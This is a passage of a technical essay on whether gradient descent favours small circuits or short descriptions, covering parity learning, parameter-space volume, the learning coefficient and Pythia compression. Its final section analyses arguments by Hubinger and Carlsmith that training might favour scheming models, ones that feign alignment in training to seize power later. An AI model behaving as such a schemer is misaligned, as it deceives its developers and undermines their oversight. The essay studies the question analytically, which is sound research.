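The formal version treats gradient descent as a statistical-query algorithm. Such an algorithm never sees individual examples, only averages over the data, each with a small error. Edelman and colleagues state the bound for a network with r weights that trains for T steps, where each component of the gradient may be wrong by up to τ. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

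where C(n, k) is the number of possible subsets, then there is at least one subset for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights stay independent of the correct answers for all T steps. A learner can get past the bound with more weights, more steps, more precise gradients (which take about 1/τ² examples) or luck.

The bound assumes uniformly random strings, a loss such as the squared error, and outputs that change at a limited rate with each weight. It also lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient, within the limit τ.

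The hardness result is weak for small problems. With 10,000 weights, τ = 0.01 and δ = ½, it covers only the first 25 steps of training when n = 50 and k = 10. When n = 100 and k = 50, it covers more than 10²⁰ steps, which is more than any training run could take. The result is therefore decisive when k grows along with n.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend the result to training on a finite set of examples. They also note that a learner able to handle examples individually can use Gaussian elimination, which implies that SGD can in principle learn parity in a reasonable time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that carefully chosen starting weights would be enough, even if the engineer did not know the subset. So the proofs cover only training on averaged, slightly inaccurate gradients, which describes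 most ordinary training fairly well.

### Progress before the loss falls

When k is small, ordinary training does find the subset. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with k from 2 to 4, using new random examples at every step. With at least one of the learning rates tried, every kind of network solved each task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, although the growth got steeper for larger n.

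In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this was not a random search, although it looks like one that eventually succeeded. A random search sometimes succeeds right away, and none of their million runs on one task did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples were used in training.

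Barak and colleagues explain the delay by a small difference in the gradient. In a hidden unit that starts with equal weights on all the bits and is active when the bits sum to a positive number, the correct answers affect the gradient slightly more at positions in the subset than at others. For 51 bits and k = 4, the standard formula for this kind of unit gives 0.0011 at positions in the subset and 0.00007 elsewhere. For k = 10, the larger figure is only about 0.000001. Because of this difference, the weights on the right bits grow faster from the beginning, long before the network's answers improve. They could see this by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

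### Width as parallel search

Edelman and colleagues studied what happens when examples are limited. In about 200,000 training runs, they varied the number of hidden units from 10 to 100,000 and the number of examples from 100 to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and fewer steps.

In their explanation, each hidden unit is a separate attempt at the search, like a lottery ticket, so a wide network is more likely to contain a lucky one. Suppose n = 50, k = 4 and each unit starts out connected to ten random bits. Only about one unit in 1,100 is connected to all four of the right bits. For that unit, the search covers 10 bits instead of 50, and by the paper's scaling rule it needs about 125 times fewer examples. A network with several thousand units will probably contain at least one such unit. But the benefit of width is limited. When Barak and colleagues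 supplied unlimited new examples for a task with 40 bits and k = 3, the training time levelled off as networks got wider.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the width a two-layer network needs to compute a parity with the width it needs to discover one. Computing the parity takes a number of units proportional to k, regardless of the string's length. But getting any information about the subset from the gradients takes about n^(k−1) · τ² units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Units that behave identically count only once, because duplicates don't help the search. The result applies to learners that leave their first layer unchanged when the measured gradient is zero.

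More examples make the gradient more precise, so they can make up for a narrower network. Under this tradeoff, the number of units times the number of examples has to reach about n^(k−1), which is 125,000 for n = 50 and k = 4.

This gives the reachability reading a plausible explanation for the compression gap. A network may need many units to find a circuit that uses only a few of them. The theorem does not establish whether training then removes the surplus units.

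### Training on the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the examples include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki arranged the k bits in a tree, multiplied them in pairs, then multiplied the results in pairs, and so on until one product remained. They trained a one-layer transformer to produce each of these products in turn. With 64 bits and k = 32, the k bits could be any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets. But each product at the bottom of the tree involves just two of the 64 bits, so it has only 2,016 possible pairs. The gradient can pick out the right pair, and Kim and Suzuki prove that a single large step is enough to learn the whole tree.

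In Kim and Suzuki's experiments with smaller steps, a network trained only on final answers never did better than chance. One that also received the correct intermediate results as inputs during training solved the task. A third network, which had to build on its own intermediate results, failed because its early mistakes spoiled the later steps. It succeeded when they added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

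Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, then gradually removed the intermediate steps. Their four-layer transformer learned a parity of 16 out of 30 bits in four stages. It received all the intermediate results in the first stage, and each later stage removed another level of the tree. The loss jumped at each change and soon recovered. By the end, the network computed the answer from the input bits alone, in one pass, with 100% accuracy. Each layer had learned one level of the tree and attended only to the two values needed for each product.

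So gradient descent can reach a compact parity circuit if the training data guides it one level at a time. But it had a lot of help, because Huang and colleagues set the network's connections between layers to match the levels of the tree, and the intermediate results revealed much of the information about the subset.

Some of the difficulty remains even when there is no subset to find. For the parity of *all* the input bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning with intermediate steps than without them.

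### Vaintrob's path argument

The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob draws a general conclusion from parity in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion with Lucius Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni. Bushnaq had proposed that training favours simple functions because they occupy more of the space of possible weights. Vaintrob objects that this leaves out whether gradient descent can find them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

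1. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so each new solution is a slight modification of the one before.
2. Training therefore prefers efficient solutions only locally, among modifications of what the network already does.
3. For a network to learn an algorithm, there has to be a "learning story", a series of improvements that leads to it from a generic start.
4. The most efficient solution often has no such story, and parity is a case where researchers can prove it.

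Vaintrob adds that a network that had already learned enough language and logic might still learn parity in a reasonable time, but by a more elaborate method than the most efficient one. A network that had learned to carry out Gaussian elimination, for example, would contain far more than k − 1 gates. He expects that networks in practice will often learn solutions more modular than the best one, and says that later training can sometimes improve them.

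Bushnaq agrees that findability matters and calls his account a simplified first approximation. But he thinks a learner that takes local steps can eventually get beyond nearby ideas. What it has learned affects which problems it works on next, and it may pick up rules, such as formal logic, that lead it to ideas a direct search would not reach. This is close to Vaintrob's detour.

Hänni made a similar objection before Vaintrob, using the example of the wheel, a simple idea that evolution has struggled to find. In a later comment, he argues that gradient descent is a completely different way of learning from choosing at random among all the weight settings that fit the data. He also says he has no good evidence on whether the random choice would generalize well.

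The third step of Vaintrob's argument needs refining. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can represent parity. They prove that if the network can represent the target, then from any imperfect setting of the weights there is a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Such a path therefore exists for parity too.

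However, the path can be almost flat. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, moving the weights a small distance ε lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as about ε^(n/2). For n = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is around 10⁻²⁵, far too little for gradient descent to follow. An explanation of how gradient descent learns therefore needs steps that improve the loss *noticeably*. This also weakens the earlier test of the reachability reading, which was whether an unbroken path of loss-lowering steps leads to a smaller circuit. If training does not follow such a path, the path may be too flat.

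### From parity to natural data

Parity is unusually hard because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. In most natural tasks, partial solutions help. For example, a network that can detect fur is already better at recognizing cats. Natural inputs are also rarely uniform, and this alone can make parity easy. Suppose each bit is a one only 10% of the time. With k = 10, each bit in the subset then has a covariance of about 0.05 with the answer (in the ±1 notation), while the other bits have none. A few thousand examples would be enough to find the subset, compared with about 10 billion for uniform bits.

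Parity is strong evidence that gradient descent cannot reach some small circuits, but that is true on every reading of the compression gap. The reachability and no-minimizing readings differ on whether training tends to find smaller circuits among those it can reach, and parity provides little evidence that it does. The best evidence for this tendency comes from runs on small datasets that showed grokking, but Barak and colleagues used weight decay in those runs, a weakness shared by much of the evidence from modular addition.

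Vaintrob thinks that, for natural data, gradient descent usually faces the same obstacle to finding a useful small circuit as it does with parity. He says that the solution favoured by parameter space alone is not learnable in any interesting real-world setting, but parity and a few algebraic tasks are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The pruned VGG-19 that trained well from fresh weights is a counterexample to the idea that small circuits are usually hard to find.

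Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language processing and program synthesis contain parity-like parts. Edelman and colleagues looked for similar effects in 16 classification tasks on tables of real data. Wider networks nearly always did better, even with few examples, and sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. A parallel search would produce this pattern, but width can improve accuracy for other reasons, and Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

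## How much of parameter space simple functions occupy

In the discussion about parity, Lucius Bushnaq proposed that training favours simple functions because they take up more of the space of possible weights. If he is right, heavy compressibility is a sign that training favours simplicity, not evidence against it.

### Spare bits in a program

Suppose a computer runs programs that are exactly L bits long, reading each one from the left and stopping when it has the instructions it needs. If the shortest instructions for a function take K bits, the other L − K bits can be anything, because the computer never reads them. At least about 2^(L−K) of the 2^L possible programs therefore compute the function, so a random program computes it with a probability of at least about 2^(−K). The table compares two functions when L is 100.

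| Shortest program | Versions, at least | Share of all programs, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 1 in about a million |
| 30 bits | 2⁷⁰ | 1 in about a billion |

A function that takes ten more bits to specify is about 1,000 times rarer among programs of a fixed length. Drawing such programs at random and keeping those that fit some data therefore tends to produce simple functions, even though nothing in the procedure rewards short programs. A 100-bit program for a function that needs only 20 bits can later be cut to 20. The other 80 bits can take any value, which makes the program compressible and also makes the draw likely to find it.

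A short program can still correspond to an enormous circuit, for example if it runs a loop a billion times.

In a network, the counterpart to the number of programs that compute a function is its parameter volume, the share of weight settings that compute the function to within a tolerance. A weight that does not affect the output can take any value, and a weight that needs only 4 bits of precision leaves 12 bits of a 16-bit number free. If all 1,000 weights in a network need only 4 bits, its function fills about 2^(−4,000) of the space, compared with 2^(−16,000) if every bit mattered.

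### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias without training any networks. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

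In fact, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

1 / (r · ln N)

where N is the number of possible functions. This gives about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.11% for the tenth. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can reveal only about the first ten. The rest assumes that the formula continues to hold for functions too rare to observe.

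The common functions were simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote out a function's 128 outputs in order and estimated how well they compress, using a method that looks for repeated patterns. The probabilities respected a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The theory proves that any bias a network has will take this form, but does not prove that a network has a bias.

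Common functions also tended to have short Boolean expressions, which combine the inputs with simple logical operations. This roughly means that a small circuit could compute them. But the randomly drawn networks that did compute them were not small, because each had 1,920 random connection weights, practically none of them zero.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also expect that once a network can express nearly all functions, adding parameters will hardly change each function's probability. A wider network would then be a larger circuit, but each function would be about as probable as before. In a four-layer image network, they again found that the more probable ways of labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs were the simpler ones.

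Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, identifies more precisely what kind of simplicity one type of network favours. It studies simplified networks that correspond one-to-one to Boolean expressions made of conditions joined by "or", such as "(A and B) or (not C)". Random draws exponentially favour functions with short expressions of this kind, and weight decay strengthens the preference. Of these results, this comes closest to showing a preference for small circuits, but it applies only to a restricted type of circuit. Computing the parity of seven bits takes only six XOR gates, for example, but an expression of this form needs 64 conditions, each involving all seven bits.

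### How strong the bias has to be

Complex functions outnumber simple ones, since about 2^K functions have complexity K. If each of these has probability 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). When a is 1, the greater number of complex functions exactly offsets their lower individual probability, and every level of complexity is equally likely. When a is 0.9, the functions with K = 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with K = 20, although each simple function is still far likelier than each complex one.

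Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the bias toward simple functions in ten-layer networks by increasing the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8. These networks used tanh units, which squeeze any sum into the range from −1 to 1. The same increase makes hardly any difference with the more common ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero.

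Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias toward simplicity did much worse than those with the stronger bias. On very complex ones, both kinds did badly. An unbiased learner, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than guessing. Even in the networks with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to make up for the far greater number of complex functions.

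Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so this comparison does not by itself show that volume caused the difference. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends without training. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the training data. The result roughly matched the complexity of the trained networks' functions for both settings of the starting weights.

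### The learning coefficient

A language model outputs probabilities rather than a yes or no, so two models almost never compute exactly the same function, and volume depends on the tolerance. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

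V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m a whole number that usually matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means a simpler solution. Halving the tolerance takes roughly λ more bits of precision across the whole network. The table shows three cases with two weights, u and v.

| Rise in loss | Settings within tolerance | λ | Volume left after tightening the tolerance 100-fold |
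| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u² + v² | A disc | 1 | 1/100 |
| u² | A strip, with v free | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| u⁴ | A wider strip, with v free | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

If every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. Idle or duplicated parts reduce it.

Volume depends on the constant c as well as on λ, so a solution with a lower λ can have a smaller volume. Suppose one solution has volume ε² and another has volume ε divided by a million. The second has the lower λ, but the first has the larger volume at every tolerance above one in a million. So λ is a better guide to volume at very tight tolerances than at the loose ones engineers use when they compress models.

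### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient to description length. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit n data points to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. The sender uses a two-part code:

1. Sender and receiver divide all the models the architecture can express into groups of nearly identical ones, with differences of at most ε. Each group gets a codeword of length log(total volume / group's volume), so common functions have short codewords.
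2. The sender transmits the codeword of the group that best fits the data.
3. The sender transmits the data, encoded with the help of that group's predictions.

A smaller ε makes the codeword longer but the encoded data shorter. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the total message then exceeds the ideal length, which a sender could reach if both sides already knew the true source of the data, by

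λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

This excess is the redundancy of the code. For a million data points and a network with 1,000 independent weights, λ is 500 and the leading term is about 10,000 bits. If λ were 50, the leading term would be about 1,000 bits. The proof assumes independent data points and a network that can reproduce their source exactly. Natural text breaks the first assumption, although one can treat each long chunk as a separate data point.

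A less formal argument leads from volume to quantization. Rounding d weights to a grid is safe if the whole grid cell around the trained weights stays within the tolerance. If the cell's volume is at most V(ε), the number of bits per weight is roughly

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

But a region with a large volume can still be too narrow in some direction to hold the cell, so this formula is only a rule of thumb.

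Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models that were all trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, they found the fewest evenly spaced values its weights could be limited to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. They estimated λ by randomly moving the weights around near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

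Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values per weight. Over long stretches of training, the relationship was almost linear, with an R² of at least 0.98, but these fits leave out the saved models that did not follow the line.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities generally rise during training. Plotting the number of values against training steps gives similar curves, so each quantity might just reflect how long a model has trained. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of *bits*, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the plots show a straight line for the number of values itself. These two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range.

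The tolerance is also large for a theory about very small tolerances. A rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls by about 39%. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With λ = 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but the Qwen3 models described earlier broke down at 2 bits. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably differ from the true values, and they compare estimates only within a single model's training. Even there, the estimates could reflect training time rather than complexity.

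Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads at random and retraining for 1,000 steps comes closest to measuring circuit size, but the results were too irregular to compare with λ.

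In most of the Pythia models, the estimated λ rose smoothly throughout training, so gradient descent was not simply minimizing it. The theory does not require it to, because the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of n · loss + λ log n, where n is the number of data points. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 100. With 10,000 data points the simple solution has the lower value, but with a million the complex one does. More data can therefore favour a more complex solution if that solution predicts better.

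### Bushnaq's error bound

Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), an essay that Bushnaq wrote at the AI company Goodfire, gives a bound that also holds when the data change. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts by treating all weight settings within some range as equally likely and gives more weight to those that predict well. Choose any predictor that the network can express. Over n examples, the learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most the sum of

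- the predictor's own total error,
- n times a tolerance ε, and
- log₂ of the total volume divided by the volume of the settings that match the predictor to within ε.

If one parameter setting in 2^1,000 matches a good predictor, the last term is 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per example with a million examples.

The learning coefficient concerns average error on data like the training data, while Bushnaq counts only parameter settings that match the predictor on *every* possible input. This makes the volume smaller, but the bound then also covers inputs unlike the training data, such as indoor photographs of animals given to a classifier trained on outdoor ones.

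The bound is useful only if good predictors have a large volume. For programs, the spare bits guarantee this when the predictor is short. Bushnaq conjectures that something similar holds for networks. Within limits on memory and running time, a Bayesian learner that uses a network would predict as well as any program, except for an extra prediction loss equal to the program's length plus a fixed amount for the architecture. He thinks this probably doesn't hold for every architecture. His definition of a network includes polynomials, for example, and he doubts that they favour short programs.

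Bushnaq had hoped to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can run general programs. The obstacle was that unused neurons constrain the parameters more than unused bits do. A neuron with a very negative bias (a constant added to its input) never fires, so its other weights can take almost any value, but the bias has to stay very negative. If half the bias's range keeps the neuron from firing, each unused neuron halves the share of parameter space that computes the function. Each halving counts as one bit, so a million unused neurons add a million bits. Bushnaq's attempts gave only a weaker guarantee, in which the number of bits is a multiple of the program's length.

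### A simple function in a large circuit

The hundred identical thermometers from the beginning show how volume can favour a simple function without favouring a small circuit. A network that adds up weighted readings gives the right temperature whenever its weights sum to 1. That is one condition on 100 weights, so the solutions form a flat 99-dimensional sheet, and λ is 1/2 for any number of thermometers. A network that reads one thermometer and one that averages all 100 lie on the same sheet and have the same λ. But a solution drawn at random from the sheet will almost certainly have 100 nonzero weights.

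This would explain the compression gap without any preference for small circuits. A function has a large volume when many of the network's weights can vary without changing it. A random draw gives those weights arbitrary values, which an engineer can later round or delete, so the network computes a simple function with a large circuit. On this account, gradient descent does not favour small circuits, as the no-minimizing reading holds, and the simplicity it does favour is closer to having a short description.

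Volume can sometimes also favour a small *working part*. A commenter on Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) gives the example of a network with four hidden units learning data produced by a network with three. If the fourth unit's output weights are zero, its input weights can take any value, which adds to the volume. But the fourth unit can also duplicate another unit and split its contribution, which leaves no idle part to remove. The wider image classifiers described earlier contained more units of both kinds. This argument therefore gives the loose-minimizer reading some support but does not predict how large the working part will be.

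Joar Skalse, who worked on some of the sampling research, guesses that fully connected networks favour functions with low Boolean circuit complexity, or something very close to it, but says researchers still need to verify this. A function's circuit complexity is the size of the smallest circuit that can compute it, so even if he is right, the trained network might be many times larger than that circuit.

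### Does gradient descent behave like a random draw?

Random draws of the weights are relevant here only if gradient descent arrives at functions with similar frequencies. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle Pérez, Skalse and Louis, tests this on several standard networks and data sets. They trained each network many times until it made no errors on the training data. They then estimated how often training arrived at each function, and how often the same function would appear among random weight settings that fit the training data.

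The two sets of probabilities agreed well, even among the tiny fraction of functions that accounted for most of the total probability. The paper concludes that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, and that most of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture rather than from SGD. It also describes smaller differences between SGD and a Bayesian sampler.

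Mingard's 2025 thesis limits this conclusion. It finds that training approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn features, meaning that they change their internal representations instead of just recombining those they started with. The networks that built up a trigonometric algorithm for modular addition clearly learned features, and large language models very likely do too. So the evidence for random sampling is weaker for the networks that matter most here.

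Parity is an extreme case. Gradient descent needs a signal in the gradient to learn it, while a learner that could draw from all the weight settings that fit the data would not. This difference is the core of Vaintrob's path argument. A commenter on Skalse's essay similarly argues that explaining why some networks memorize modular addition requires distinguishing SGD from sampling. Skalse replies that memorized solutions also have some volume, so a random draw would sometimes find them too. He asks whether SGD finds them much more often than their volume predicts. Nobody in the discussion had an answer, although one could count memorized solutions in small networks.

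### A bound that works in one direction

Skalse mainly criticizes the inference from a low learning coefficient to a simple function. He constructs a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four or less. He arranges its parameters so that, by his account, a complicated polynomial has a lower learning coefficient than a simple one that fits the same data. The theorems still apply to this learner, but it is biased toward the complicated polynomial. He concludes that the theory cannot explain why neural networks do well on new data without an added assumption about how weights map to functions.

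Daniel Murfet, who later worked on the Pythia study, agreed that such learners can exist. He distinguished between how a model with so many parameters *can* do well on new data and why neural networks actually do. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question but is far from answering the second, and Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

Other commenters called the polynomial example pathological because its parameters are redundant in the same way everywhere. Neural networks also have redundancies that depend on the function. For instance, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and this hidden corner can be moved along the line without changing the network's output. Simpler functions have more hidden corners, so more weights can vary without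 affecting the output. This makes a link between λ and simplicity plausible for neural networks, but does not prove it.

Skalse's own explanation relies on random sampling and on the bound relating probability to complexity. A reply in the same discussion shows why that bound is also incomplete. One way to describe a function is to describe the architecture and then specify the region of weight space that computes the function, which takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The shortest description cannot be longer than this one, so

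K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(architecture) + constant

Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant), where the constant now depends on the architecture. This bound rules out a large volume for complex functions, but it allows simple functions to have a very small one. It also holds for polynomials and any other learner that is easy to describe, including ones that predict badly, so it doesn't explain why neural networks give a large volume to so many *useful* simple functions. They don't do this for all of them, since a feedforward network, for example, has no convenient way to represent a short program that contains a loop.

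Compression results can mislead for the same reason. If a network tolerates coarse rounding of nearly all its weights, its function probably occupies a large volume of parameter space and so has a short description. But a network can resist compression even when its function is simple, because the architecture may represent that function awkwardly. The 311-parameter adder, for example, lost few parameters to truncation even though addition has a very short description.

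## What the readings mean for simplicity arguments about scheming

If training favours simple functions, it may also favour models with simple goals. Some researchers see this as a reason to expect schemers, which behave well in training only to gain power later. An honest model has to care about what its developers want, which may be complicated, while a schemer can care about almost anything, including something simple. How much this difference matters depends on which kind of simplicity training favours, and how strongly.

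### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger (2022) gave a detailed version of the argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then get a perfect score, and he compares them to people who follow the Bible:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in, as Jesus Christ shares God's values.
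- A corrigibly aligned model wants to find out what the developers want and then do it, like Martin Luther studying the Bible.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, obeys for the sake of something else, like Blaise Pascal, who wants to avoid hell.

Hubinger compares internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and scheming models, dividing each into a world model (its knowledge), an optimization procedure (its planning method) and an objective (its goal). All three need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only their objectives differ in length. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole training goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a reliable way to identify that goal. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term objective available, such as making paperclips. As developers train for more complicated goals, the first two objectives get longer while the schemer's stays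 the same length.

This argument is about description length. Hubinger accepts that a schemer needs more computation, because it has to work out that playing along serves its goal. But he says it needs no extra weights for this, since it can use knowledge and planning skills that every capable model has. On his account, a preference for less computation would count against schemers.

He doubts that developers can rely on such a preference. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained translation models of different sizes, and the smallest ones that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. He concludes that selecting for the least computation produces models that generalize badly. But the experiment doesn't isolate computation, because having fewer weights also limits how long a network's description can be. Still, his position resembles the no-minimizing reading,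 in which training favours some kind of simplicity but not small circuits, so heavy compressibility doesn't count against his argument.

The argument also assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly toward this view, citing grokking and work by Mingard and colleagues comparing gradient descent with random sampling. Both now look like weaker evidence, because grokking often depends on weight decay and the sampling comparison doesn't hold when networks learn features.

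### The cost of pointing at a goal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He thinks much of the discussion is vague about what "simple" means, and he separates two meanings. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it is a description length. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, which is closer to circuit size. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it does not depend on the choice of programming language and concerns a resource that training has to work with.

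He also warns against calling a goal simple just because training is likely to produce a goal of that type. Training may easily produce some goal from a large set even if no single goal in the set is simple.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simple goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took one parameter, rather than the million for honesty, would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

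But a schemer already has to understand honesty to fake it, so an honest goal adds only a *pointer*, something in the network that marks an existing concept as the goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to understand, but once a model understands both, it is unclear why pursuing one should take more parameters than pursuing the other. A commenter on Hubinger's talk makes a similar objection: a schemer needs some way to refer to the training goal when it plans how to score well, and an honest model could use the same reference as its objective.

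Pointers might still differ in length. Suppose the model represents 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵. Labels of 50 bits are enough to distinguish them all, so an efficient labelling averages at most 50 bits. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest honest goal has a label of roughly average length and that each bit takes one parameter. On those assumptions, even if the schemer's pointer took no parameters, it would save at most 50, one twenty-billionth of the model.

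This is a rough upper estimate from a toy picture, as Carlsmith says. It also leaves out any extra parameters the schemer might need. He notes that reasoning about when to defect might require some, and if it required more than 50, the honest model would be smaller. Hubinger rules this out by assuming that all models share one general planning procedure. That assumption is less plausible if a network's goals and skills consist of many overlapping habits, with no separate slot for a goal.

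### Does a simpler goal free useful parameters?

Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could affect what training selects. Simplicity could raise a model's reward, or training could favor simpler models even when rewards are equal. He finds one story of the first kind most convincing, in which a simpler algorithm uses fewer parameters and the model can use the rest to do better at its task.

This argument works only if capacity is scarce. A network that already has many idle or duplicated weights gains nothing from 50 more spare ones. Image classifiers such as AlexNet are therefore poor candidates, and language models trained on a lot of text are better ones.

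Even with no spare capacity at all, the gain would be minute. The part of the loss due to limited size is proportional to N^(−α), so freeing a small fraction x of the N parameters lowers that part by a fraction of about αx. Suppose α is 0.3 and limited size adds 0.05 to the loss. For 50 parameters in a trillion, the improvement is

0.05 × 0.3 × (50 / 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹³

Saving a million parameters would improve the loss by only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Both figures are far smaller than the ordinary variation in loss between training batches. If parameters were scarce, devoting some to deception would also increase a schemer's loss. So compressibility removes only a benefit that was already close to zero.

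### Fifty parameters or fifty bits

If simplicity is an extra criterion, the same 50 parameters can make no difference or a large one. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith makes the comparison that follows. It takes Carlsmith's figure as given, counts one bit per parameter, and assumes that an honest model and a schemer score equally well in training and differ only in their pointers.

On the loose-minimizer reading, training tends to produce smaller circuits but leaves some slack. Suppose training ranks models by size, and the finished circuit's size has a standard deviation of 1% between runs. For a trillion parameters, that is 10 billion parameters, or 200 million times the schemer's saving. If the slack in the two models is independent, the schemer has a 50.00000014% chance of being the smaller one.

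The result changes if both models have the same slack. Different amounts of slack can hide a small difference in the number of parameters the models need. But if the two models share every unnecessary weight, the schemer is smaller by exactly 50 parameters, and a strict ranking by size selects it every time.

Two separate training runs will not leave the same number of unneeded parameters to within 50. Two possible next versions of one partly trained model might, because they have nearly everything in common. But gradient descent would then have to respond reliably to a difference of 50 parameters while leaving billions of unneeded ones in place. The pruning experiments show no sign of such sensitivity, since wide networks relied on many more parameters than narrow ones that reached the same loss.

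The reading that gradient descent does not minimize circuit size allows a stronger version of the simplicity argument. Suppose that training favours functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, and that a function's probability falls with its description length K as 2^(−K), as it does for random programs. A model whose goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe is then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely. Network size does not affect this ratio because it cancels when one model's probability is divided by the other's.

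| What training prefers | Slack in the two models | Effect of a saving of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller circuits | Independent, varying by 1% | Practically none |
| Smaller circuits | Identical | Selects the schemer every time |
| Shorter descriptions, as 2^(−K) | Cancels out | Odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 for the schemer |
| Neither | Any | None |

Much of the disagreement between Hubinger and Carlsmith reflects the difference between the first and third rows. Carlsmith compares the saving with the size of the whole model. He reads Hubinger as assuming that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but says he does not assume this himself.

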